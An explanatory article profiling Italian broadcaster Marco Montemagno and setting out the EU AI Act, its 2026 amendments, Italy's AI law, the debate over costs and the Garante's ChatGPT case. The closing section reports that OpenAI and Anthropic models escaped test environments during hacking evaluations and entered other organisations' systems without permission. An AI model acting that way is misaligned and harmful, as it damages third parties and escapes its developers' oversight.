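# Marco Montemagno on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

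## Who is Marco Montemagno, and what has he said about Europe's AI rules?

Marco Montemagno, who goes by "Monty", is an Italian digital entrepreneur, broadcaster and author who explains technology and business to a general audience, mostly on video. He has worked on the internet since blogs were new, and he now regularly covers artificial intelligence (AI). Many of his followers are entrepreneurs and professionals whose work may come under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and is applying it in stages, while businesses and politicians argue over whether it protects Europeans or holds their companies back.

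### Career

Montemagno has a law degree, according to Favikon's *Who is Marco Montemagno?*, a profile by a company that sells data on online creators, but he went into the internet business instead of law. He co-founded Blogosfere, an Italian network of blogs, and ran it as chief executive until the company Populis bought it, according to CSA Speakers' *Marco Montemagno*. CSA Speakers is one of several agencies that hire him out for events, and these agencies wrote most of the biographical material about him. Their facts are useful, but they have an interest in making him sound important.

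He also presented *Reporter Diffuso*, a Saturday-morning programme about the internet on Sky's Italian news channel, SkyTG24. The programme ran for seven years, and he interviewed "thousands" of people from technology and media on it, according to his profile on Clarity.fm, a site that offers advice from entrepreneurs. He has also interviewed Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, in front of 1,500 people, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. He has hosted large technology conferences, including LeWeb in Paris, according to Promotivate Speaker Agency's *Marco Montemagno*.

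Montemagno founded Reboot Italy, which promoted new media and digital technology to politicians. He also advised private organisations and the Italian government on internet law, particularly copyright and file sharing. These subjects are separate from AI regulation, and CSA Speakers does not say when he gave the advice or what he recommended.

By 2013 Montemagno was living in the United Kingdom and starting another company, SuperSummit, which he described in a 12 October 2013 interview with FinSMEs, a site that covers startup financing. Selected experts would each hold one live online event a year, much as selected experts had each opened a blog at Blogosfere. Anyone could watch live for free, and the company would earn money by selling access to the recordings and passes to businesses. Montemagno, then 41, had raised money from investors for earlier companies but preferred to start this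 one without them. He said founders celebrate when outside money arrives but also give up some control over the business. Asked about Italy's startups, he said "we need less novel writing and more revenues!"

That remark is a founder's complaint about other founders. He did not mention regulation in the interview, and the Commission proposed the AI Act more than seven years later.

In the same year he and six others founded StartupItalia!, a Milan company with an online platform for students, entrepreneurs and investors, according to Zonebourse's *Marco Montemagno*. He also founded Up, a Milan company that sells professional training and coaching. Filippo Satolli has been its chief executive since 2022. Montemagno published the books *People are Media: Digital Business in the Selfie Era* in 2018, *Codice Montemagno* in 2019 and *Tutto Montemagno* in 2021.

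His current projects, as Celebrity Speakers' *Marco Montemagno* lists them, include Monty!, a digital platform about innovation, skills and personal growth, and Superheroes, a community and media project for entrepreneurs. He speaks at events in Italian or English, for a fee that the agency puts at over £20,000. He also publishes a podcast, *Il Podcast di Marco Montemagno*, and a newsletter with more than 200,000 subscribers. Favikon's figures for his social media accounts, which date from mid-2025 at the latest, give an idea of the scale:

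| Channel | Followers | Output | Average reactions per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 887,000 | 16.4 videos a month | 1,200 |
| Instagram | 684,400 | 12 posts a month | 395 |
| TikTok | 450,400 | 5.7 videos a week | 642 |
| LinkedIn | 375,000 | 24 posts a month | 205 |
| Twitter (now X) | 67,600 | 3.8 posts a week | 26 |

These accounts have about 2.5 million followers in total, somewhat fewer than the "over 3 million" Favikon gives, and people who follow him on several channels are counted more than once. His posts also get few reactions for accounts of this size. A typical LinkedIn post draws a response from about one follower in 1,800. Still, probably few people who talk about technology to Italian businesses have an audience this large, and what he told it about the AI Act would matter for how small firms understand the law.

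### The AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the first comprehensive regulation of AI in the world, according to the Consiglio regionale dell'Umbria (2025), an Italian regional assembly. It sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. It bans a few uses, including social scoring, the rating of people on their behaviour. Il Piccolo's *Ci sono un americano, un cinese…* (2024) illustrated social scoring with a system in China under which hiring a vehicle can depend on having paid one's fines and taxes. "High-risk" uses are legal but carry heavy duties. Il Piccolo's examples were decisions on loans and benefits, the screening of job applicants and the management of staff, where organisations must guard against bias in the data behind the system. Uses such as chatbots carry lighter transparency duties, because people should know that they are dealing with a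 machine. Most other uses face few new obligations or none. The same technique can therefore be high-risk when it sorts job applications but face few or no new obligations when it sorts holiday photographs. General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and run inside many products, have their own rules. Their makers must disclose some information about how they trained them, and the most powerful models face stricter requirements, according to GZERO's *How to govern the unknown*, an interview with one of the Act's negotiators. Fines can reach 7% of a company's annual worldwide revenue.

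The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, reached a political agreement on it on 9 December 2023, as Borsari (2024) noted in *Change of scenery. Objective of the AI Act is a digital-leading Europe*. Each institution then had to approve the text separately, so sources give different dates for its adoption. The journalist Soumoshree Mukherjee dates it to March 2024, when the Parliament voted. Samila (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, dates it to May, when the Council's approval completed the process. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were not yet binding. The first of them began to apply in February 2025.

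### Montemagno's statements on AI regulation

On 24 October 2024, less than three months after the AI Act entered into force, Montemagno gave a free public talk on the future of technology, business and AI. He spoke at the Italian campus of H-FARM, a company that runs schools and supports startups. H-FARM's published account covers his career and the themes of the talk, but it contains no transcript and does not mention the Act.

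Web and news searches found no direct or reported statement by Montemagno on the AI Act or European AI regulation, and no published criticism of such a statement. Most of his output is video and audio, which text searches cover only through titles, descriptions and any available transcripts, so he may have made comments that the searches missed.

That caution matters because Montemagno publishes so much. Based on Favikon's figures, he posts about 40 videos a month on YouTube and TikTok combined. If he has kept up that pace, he has published more than a thousand since the Act entered into force, and he could have praised the law in some and attacked it in others. His background doesn't settle the question either, because a founder with a law degree who has advised a government and sold courses to entrepreneurs might see the Act as a protection, a handicap or both.

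## What does the AI Act ask of an Italian business owner or creator?

Most of the entrepreneurs and creators in Montemagno's audience probably use AI made by other companies, and the AI Act puts far fewer duties on users than on makers. Their duties depend on what they use the AI for. For example, an imaginary five-person advertising agency in Milan with an annual turnover of €2 million runs a customer chatbot on its website, publishes video adverts with a synthetic presenter, and ranks job applicants with a tool bought from a software company.

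### Provider or deployer

The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge" (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*). A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Obligations on deployers* notes. Someone who animates an old family photograph for a birthday is therefore not a deployer, but a creator who does the same in a sponsored video is, even without a company or employees.

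The Milan agency is the deployer of its hiring tool and its video generator, and the companies that make them are the providers. If the agency subscribes to a finished chatbot, the supplier is the provider. The agency becomes the provider if it pays a developer to build a chatbot and launches it under its own name, even though it wrote none of the code. Building the chatbot on another company's general-purpose AI model does not make the agency the provider of that model.

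The agency could also become a provider without meaning to. A company becomes one if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. If the agency cancelled its hiring tool and used the customer chatbot to rank applications instead, it would take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The chatbot's original supplier would have to help with documentation and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not change its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers of general chatbots have good reason to specify this, and the agency would then have to meet its duties without their help.

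### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The EU changed much of the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published in the Official Journal of the European Union. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. The legislators explained in the preamble that the national authorities and the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

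| Date | What starts to apply | What the Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; AI literacy duty | Softer literacy duty from 27 July 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models | Start date unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties | Four more months for some suppliers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | New bans |
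| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national sandboxes | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

The Act therefore applies only in part today and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Guides for employers from before July 2026 may still list August as the start date for the hiring rules. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery, an important industry in Italy, largely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also highlights the larger enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.

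### Prohibited uses

The bans apply to providers and deployers of any size. Besides social scoring, they cover harmful manipulation and, except for medical or safety reasons, software that infers people's emotions at work. An ordinary advertising agency is unlikely to break most of these bans, but using a hiring tool that claims to read enthusiasm in a candidate's face might violate the one on inferring emotions.

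The newest bans, in force since 2 December 2026, cover child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. A deployer breaks these bans only by using a system to make such material. If the agency makes shoe adverts with an image generator that lacks proper safeguards, it does not break them, though the supplier may have. A supplier may not sell a system intended to make such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces it. Fashion clients can still use virtual try-on tools if the tools expose no intimate parts or the person shown has explicitly consented.

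### High-risk systems: ranking job applicants

The agency's heaviest duties will come from the hiring tool, which is a high-risk system, and will apply from 2 December 2027. Most of the work falls on the supplier, which must manage the tool's risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The supplier must also put its name on the system or the accompanying documents, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended law. Before selling the tool, the supplier must show that it complies, but it can do the check itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment.

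The agency itself must follow the supplier's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, use suitable data and monitor the results. If it finds a risk, it must suspend the tool and inform those concerned, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). In a firm of five, the competent person is probably the owner, who will need to understand the rankings well enough to overrule them.

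The agency must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Before using such a system on its own staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it must tell them and their representatives, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page explains. It does not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how a system may affect people's rights. That duty applies to public authorities and to deployers that assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices, according to Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

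Some tools are exempt from the high-risk rules because they do only a narrow task, such as sorting CVs by language. The agency cannot rely on this exemption because ranking applicants on their personal data is profiling, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

A transitional rule is more likely to help. The high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The relevant date is when the supplier first sold that type and model, not when the customer bought it. The agency could buy a 2027 tool in 2029 and, if the design was the same, neither it nor the supplier would have the high-risk duties. Hiring software changes often, so many tools will probably lose this exemption within a few years. Still, the rule is strange for a safety law, because it gives suppliers a reason to launch before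 the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards.

Applicants have some protection in the meantime, because the GDPR already governs what employers do with applicants' data. The Omnibus also lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to test a system for bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The law does not require deployers to run these tests.

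### Transparency: chatbots, deepfakes and text

The transparency duties matter most to small businesses today. They apply from 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) confirmed that the delay for high-risk systems did not affect these duties.

The provider of a chatbot must build in a notice telling users that it is AI, unless this is obvious. If the agency bought a finished chatbot, the supplier is responsible for this. The agency should still check that the notice appears on its website and should not hide it behind a human name and photograph. If the agency had the chatbot built under its own name, the agency is responsible for building in the notice.

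The supplier of the video generator used for the adverts must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Suppliers whose generators were already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Viewers may never notice this mark, so the agency must also tell them when an advert contains a deepfake. It must do so clearly, and no later than when they first see the advert.

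The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the presenter is a copy of a real actor, the advert needs a label, even if the actor agreed to it for a fee. If the presenter is invented, it is less clear that a label is required, because the definition refers to "existing persons". But the advert could still count as a deepfake if it shows a real shop in a scene that never happened. A label takes only a few words, so the agency would be wise to use one in both cases.

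The rule is lighter for work that is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The creator must still disclose the AI-made content, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work, for example in the credits. A comedian who puts an AI-generated prime minister in a sketch does not need to keep a banner on screen throughout. The lighter rule probably does not cover an advert in which a lifelike presenter recommends a face cream, even if the agency calls it creative, because viewers have little reason to think they are watching fiction.

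For text, the disclosure duty covers only what someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, so slogans and product descriptions are exempt. Even a public-interest text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A creator who uses a chatbot to draft a newsletter about pensions, checks it and publishes it under her own name can leave the label off. A website that automatically publishes AI-written election news has to label it. The exception is for text only, so if the creator turned the newsletter into a podcast with a realistic clone of her voice, she would have to disclose that the voice is AI-generated.

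The Commission has written guidelines on these duties, which it said would apply only once formally adopted in every EU language. A code of practice also has a section for deployers on how to label deepfakes and public-interest text. The guidelines are not binding and the code is voluntary, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, but the agency must meet the duties whether or not it signs the code.

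### AI literacy

Every provider and deployer must train its staff, whatever the risk of its systems. The original Act required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the Omnibus, they must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The training should suit what people already know and how they use AI. For the agency, a few hours on its own tools and a short record of the session would probably be enough, with more time for whoever reads the applicant rankings. The Commission's online repository has examples of more than 40 training initiatives from companies and public bodies, according to its page *AI talent skills and literacy*. The Act sets no specific maximum fine for breaching the AI literacy duty, but member states can set penalties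 for any infringement of the Act.

### Fines

Fines for large companies are capped at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the cap is the lower of the two, according to the text of *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. SMEs are roughly firms with fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of up to €50 million, and self-employed creators also count.

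| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | Ceiling for the Milan agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | €35 million | 7% | €140,000 |
| Transparency duties and deployers' high-risk duties | €15 million | 3% | €60,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% | €20,000 |

If the agency fails to label a deepfake, it therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000 under the Act. A €15 million fine would be seven and a half times its annual turnover. The percentage is the lower figure for practically every SME, because 3% of turnover reaches €15 million only at a turnover of €500 million. The Omnibus extended this relief to companies that have just outgrown SME status, but not for prohibited uses.

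These are maximums. When authorities set a fine, they must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate, how far the firm cooperated and the firm's size. For a five-person business, €60,000 could still equal one employee's annual salary.

In Italy, the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) is responsible for inspections and fines under Law 132/2025, the national AI law published in September 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Parliament gave the government twelve months from the law's entry into force to set out the details of these powers and the procedure for fines. If the company that supplies the Milan agency's chatbot also makes the underlying model, the AI Office in Brussels will normally supervise that company, while the Milan agency answers to ACN. The Garante keeps its powers over personal data.

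### Help for small firms

Small firms can also get help with compliance, though most of it is for those that build AI. SMEs that provide high-risk systems can fill in a simplified form for their technical documentation. Until the Omnibus, only microenterprises could use a simplified quality management system, but now all SMEs can, unless they have partner or linked companies.

Each member state must also have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. In a sandbox, a company agrees a plan with the authorities, then develops and tests its AI system under their supervision for a limited time before launch. If it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, it will not face administrative fines under the Act for breaches during the tests, but it remains liable for any damage. ACN and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) are to run Italy's sandboxes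 together. The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

Italy's law also authorises up to €1 billion of investment in companies that work on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, including innovative SMEs. None of this does much for the Milan agency while it only uses other companies' tools. The agency benefits mainly from the lower fines and free guidance.

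### What Italian law adds

Law 132/2025 has applied since 10 October 2025, according to the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). Under one article, the law creates no new obligations beyond the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose AI models, but other articles regulate how people use AI in their work.

Professionals may use AI only for supporting tasks, and their own intellectual work must prevail. They must also tell clients which AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language. The law gives no test for whether human work prevails, and the article on the professions sets no penalty of its own. The article plainly covers lawyers and accountants, but it may cover many other professions too. Law professor Giuseppe Corasaniti, quoted by the engineers' council CNI, thinks the law matters for all intellectual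 professions, with or without a professional order. On that reading, a freelance copywriter who drafts slogans with a chatbot should tell the client, even though the AI Act requires no label on the slogans.

Employers must inform workers about AI in the cases set out in an existing Italian decree on employment conditions. The Milan agency should check its hiring tool against that decree now instead of waiting for December 2027. Children under 14 need a parent or guardian's consent to use AI, which matters if a client wants a chatbot for a toy brand.

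The law also amended Italy's copyright act, which now protects "human" works, including those made with AI's help, if they result from the author's intellectual work. A creator who rewrites and rearranges an AI draft has a reasonable claim to protection, but one who publishes the unedited answer to a one-line prompt probably has none, so competitors could copy it freely.

Italy has added a criminal offence to the AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes. Anyone who causes a person unjust harm by spreading, without that person's consent, AI-falsified images, video or voices that can pass as genuine faces one to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but not if, for example, the victim is a public authority targeted because of its functions. If the agency modelled its presenter on a real actor without asking, labelling the advert might help it argue that the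 advert could not deceive anyone, but it would still lack the actor's consent.

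## Does the AI Act protect citizens or hold European companies back?

Critics of the AI Act think it makes AI more expensive to build in Europe, so companies will build it elsewhere. Supporters think it prevents real harms, and that companies will find one set of rules easier to follow than 27. Montemagno has no recorded position on this. Both sides could be right, because a law can protect people and still be costly for companies. The two sides disagree mostly about the size of each effect, and researchers have studied the costs far more than the benefits.

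### Compliance costs

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated what the planned law would cost. The Brussels think tank CEPS led the work for the Commission. The researchers took a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks each requirement would create, and estimated the cost of those tasks.

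| Requirement for a high-risk system | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. But companies would do some of this work anyway, such as checking that a system is accurate, and they would get faster with practice. So the researchers cut their estimate for 2025 by about 36%, to roughly €18,700 per system. They left out outside lawyers' fees, which ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour. Forty hours at the top rate would cost €64,000, more than twice the original estimate for one system.

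Renda and colleagues also assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. On that basis, they put the total cost to the global AI industry at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, made headlines with a figure of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) objected that the Center had probably applied the 17% to all investment in AI, although most AI would not be high-risk. Applying it to a tenth of that investment would give about €3 billion.

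Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's paper, defended it in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), saying the debate depended on how many systems would count as high-risk. CEPS has the better argument on this point, because the Act regulates particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, software that grades students is high-risk, but software that books classrooms is not.

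Mueller also said he had counted the cost of a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. Commission staff had left it out because they believed most AI companies already had one. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. A startup whose only product cost €170,000 to develop would spend more on the system than it had on the product. A company with 50 such products could spread the initial cost across them, at about €3,900 to €6,600 each. So the Act could favour large companies even though its rules are the same for everyone.

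The researchers thought this expense might deter new companies from developing high-risk AI, but they expected only a moderate effect on small firms' survival if the law covered high-risk systems alone. They also cited a lower estimate of €80,000 to €160,000 for an organisation with 100 employees. The Digital Omnibus has since let more small firms use a simplified system, so the actual cost may be even lower.

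These figures are for companies that develop AI. A business that buys a finished product, like the Milan agency with its hiring tool, pays for the supplier's compliance only through the price. It still has to spend time on its own duties, such as overseeing the tool.

### Delay and investment

Uncertainty can also be expensive, because a company that can't tell whether its product is high-risk may pay lawyers, postpone the launch or start in another market. Renda and colleagues examined 408 position papers from the public consultation the Commission held before proposing the law. At least 74 of them said the definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed improvement, while only 46 mentioned compliance costs in general. The law now lists the high-risk uses, but the technical standards that explain how to comply with it are late.

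In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause the Act for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapping. The Omnibus later delayed the duties for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models. The delay gave companies more time, but those that had prepared for the original date had spent money earlier than necessary.

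Not all small companies oppose the law. In *The AI Act*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance supports regulation as the only way to achieve trustworthy and fair AI, but warns that high compliance costs could easily cripple small firms. It also asked for a study of the Act's benefits and its actual impact on SMEs.

The former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi criticised EU regulation more broadly in his September 2024 report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also noted that nearly 30% of Europe's "unicorns", startups that reached a value of $1 billion, moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States. These moves show that Europe has trouble keeping successful companies, but the AI Act cannot have caused them because it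 was not yet law. Draghi also blamed a lack of finance and the divisions between national markets.

### What the GDPR did to apps

It is too early to measure the AI Act's effect on innovation, so critics often point to the GDPR. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated that the GDPR would reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run, but did not put a value on the privacy people gained.

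This is serious evidence that a European digital law can reduce innovation, but it is only partly relevant to the AI Act. The GDPR affects almost every business that holds customers' data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply to a small share of AI systems. A company that earns thousands of euros from each customer for its hiring software also has more reason to comply than the developer of a free app with few users, who can easily abandon it. However, the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to show that they comply before they sell them, and the GDPR has no such general requirement. The AI Act may therefore affect fewer products but burden each of them more.

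### The harms the Act targets

Renda and colleagues also reviewed the harms AI can cause and found that bias and discrimination were perhaps the best documented. They warned about manipulation, threats to privacy and unsafe products. Law enforcement bodies in more than half of EU countries already used AI, including to predict crime, which raised concerns about unlawful data collection and arbitrary risk scores.

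People often cannot protect themselves from these harms. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool may never learn that it ranks women below equally qualified men, because the bias is visible only when someone compares many applications, and the applicant sees just one. This is a good reason to make suppliers check for bias before selling the tool instead of relying on applicants to sue afterwards. The checks may still fail, because a supplier can test carefully and miss a bias, and most suppliers will assess their own compliance.

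Supporters also argue that common rules help companies, because customers are more willing to buy AI they trust and because suppliers avoid 27 different national laws. Without an EU law, a supplier in Turin that sold hiring software in Italy, France and Germany might have to meet three sets of requirements. The AI Act largely prevents this, but Italy has added its own duties for professionals and employers, and national authorities may enforce the same rules differently.

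### Other explanations for Europe's lag

In 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit that the EU was "late to the race" because its regulations had held back technological progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford accepts that Europe is far behind the United States in technology but attributes most of the gap to causes other than regulation.

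In a March 2024 draft of the article, Bradford lists four obstacles for European companies. Europe's digital market is still divided, which makes it harder for a company to grow beyond its home country. Its capital markets give growing companies too little money. Its bankruptcy laws punish failure severely, so founders take fewer risks. Europe also has no active immigration policy to attract foreign talent.

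The gap is large. European companies made up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, against 73% for American companies, according to 2020 figures that Bradford cites. US companies also invested six times as much in AI as European ones, and China was ahead of the EU in AI patent filings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers it tracked, China had 15%, and the EU shared the remaining 10% with the rest of the world.

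The timing supports Bradford. Amazon, Google and Facebook all became giants before the GDPR applied in 2018, and OpenAI released ChatGPT before the AI Act became law, so neither law can be the reason those companies started in America.

Even if Bradford is right, a law that contributes little to the gap with America can still stop many small products from reaching the market, as the study of apps suggests. Regulation also affects the other causes of the gap, because differences between national rules help divide the European market and investors consider regulation when they decide where to put their money. Repealing the AI Act would not give a Milan startup American investors or a European bankruptcy law, but Europe's scarce capital makes a €200,000 compliance bill harder to pay.

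### Italy's block on ChatGPT

In spring 2023, the Garante used the GDPR to stop ChatGPT from operating in Italy, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. The case shows what can happen when a European regulator intervenes against a popular AI product, but not how the AI Act works.

The Garante began its inquiry after press reports about a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. One of its main objections was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban and ordered OpenAI to make several changes, and Italians regained access on 28 April.

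OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave EU users a form to refuse the use of their data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It also introduced age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits Italy's Garante with these changes, which took only weeks. The Irish authority also persuaded Meta, without a fine, to pause for almost a year its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta added better notices and ways to object before it resumed.

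The block also hurt people who used ChatGPT at work, but researchers have found it hard to measure by how much. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% in the first two business days. That figure covers only programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their likelihood of releasing a new version of their software fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. The study's broader measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did the results for programmers without an organisation.

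The two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It uses data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares how activity changed in Italy between 27–30 March and 3–6 April 2023 with how it changed in Austria, France and Spain. This helps separate the effect of the block from anything that affected all four countries, such as the approach of Easter.

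They found no significant overall effect on output, although Italians became less likely to resolve reported problems in software. Experienced programmers' output did not change significantly. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce any output on a given day in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of the code changes they suggested. Beginners may have done more because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they could not easily correct, or because it had been distracting them.

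The study covers only public projects and only four working days after the block began. It also counts anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which will misclassify some people. Programmers could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, and interest in ways around the block rose sharply. The AI of 2023 was much worse at programming than today's, so a similar block now could do more harm. The results are a poor basis for the claim that the Garante crippled Italian programmers, but they don't show that blocking AI is harmless.

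The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It accused the company of training its models without first identifying a legal basis, giving users too little information and having no age checks. It also accused OpenAI of not reporting the data breach to the Garante and not running an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. Along with the fine, the Garante ordered a six-month campaign in the Italian media. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

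The judgment by the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) depended on which country's authority had the power to act. When a company has its only EU base in one country, the GDPR makes that country's authority the lead regulator for cases that affect several countries. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had notified OpenAI of proceedings against it. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before that date. The judge disagreed and held that, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision, it should have transferred the case to Ireland.

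OpenAI escaped the fine, but the court never examined whether the company had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes. When the court ruled, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The Garante's temporary ban led to changes in the product within weeks, but its fine took more than a year and a half and was then overturned.

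The case also shows that EU countries can enforce the same law differently. Italy blocked ChatGPT while the rest of the EU continued to use it. The AI Act may avoid this problem for general-purpose models, because the AI Office in Brussels supervises their makers and a company cannot change its regulator by opening an office in Dublin. National authorities will still enforce the rules for most high-risk systems, such as hiring tools.

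### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and its first major test involves OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer, both companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments while the companies were assessing the models' hacking abilities. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reports that the models reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

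The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. The Commission plans to open formal investigations as early as December, Bloomberg reported. The Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their annual sales.

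The Commission may first have to show that the Act applies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market, and the companies could argue that this covers their experiments. But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and these models attacked real organisations. The Act also requires makers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. It would be strange if that duty did not cover a model that breaks into another company's computers during a test, but the exemption is broad enough to give the companies a serious argument.

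The investigations could show whether the Commission can get information from powerful AI companies and make them change how they test their models. They will provide little evidence about the burden on European firms, because both companies are American and far larger than the startups that worry about compliance costs. They also cannot show whether the Act protects people from unfair rejection by hiring tools, because the duties for those tools do not apply until December 2027.
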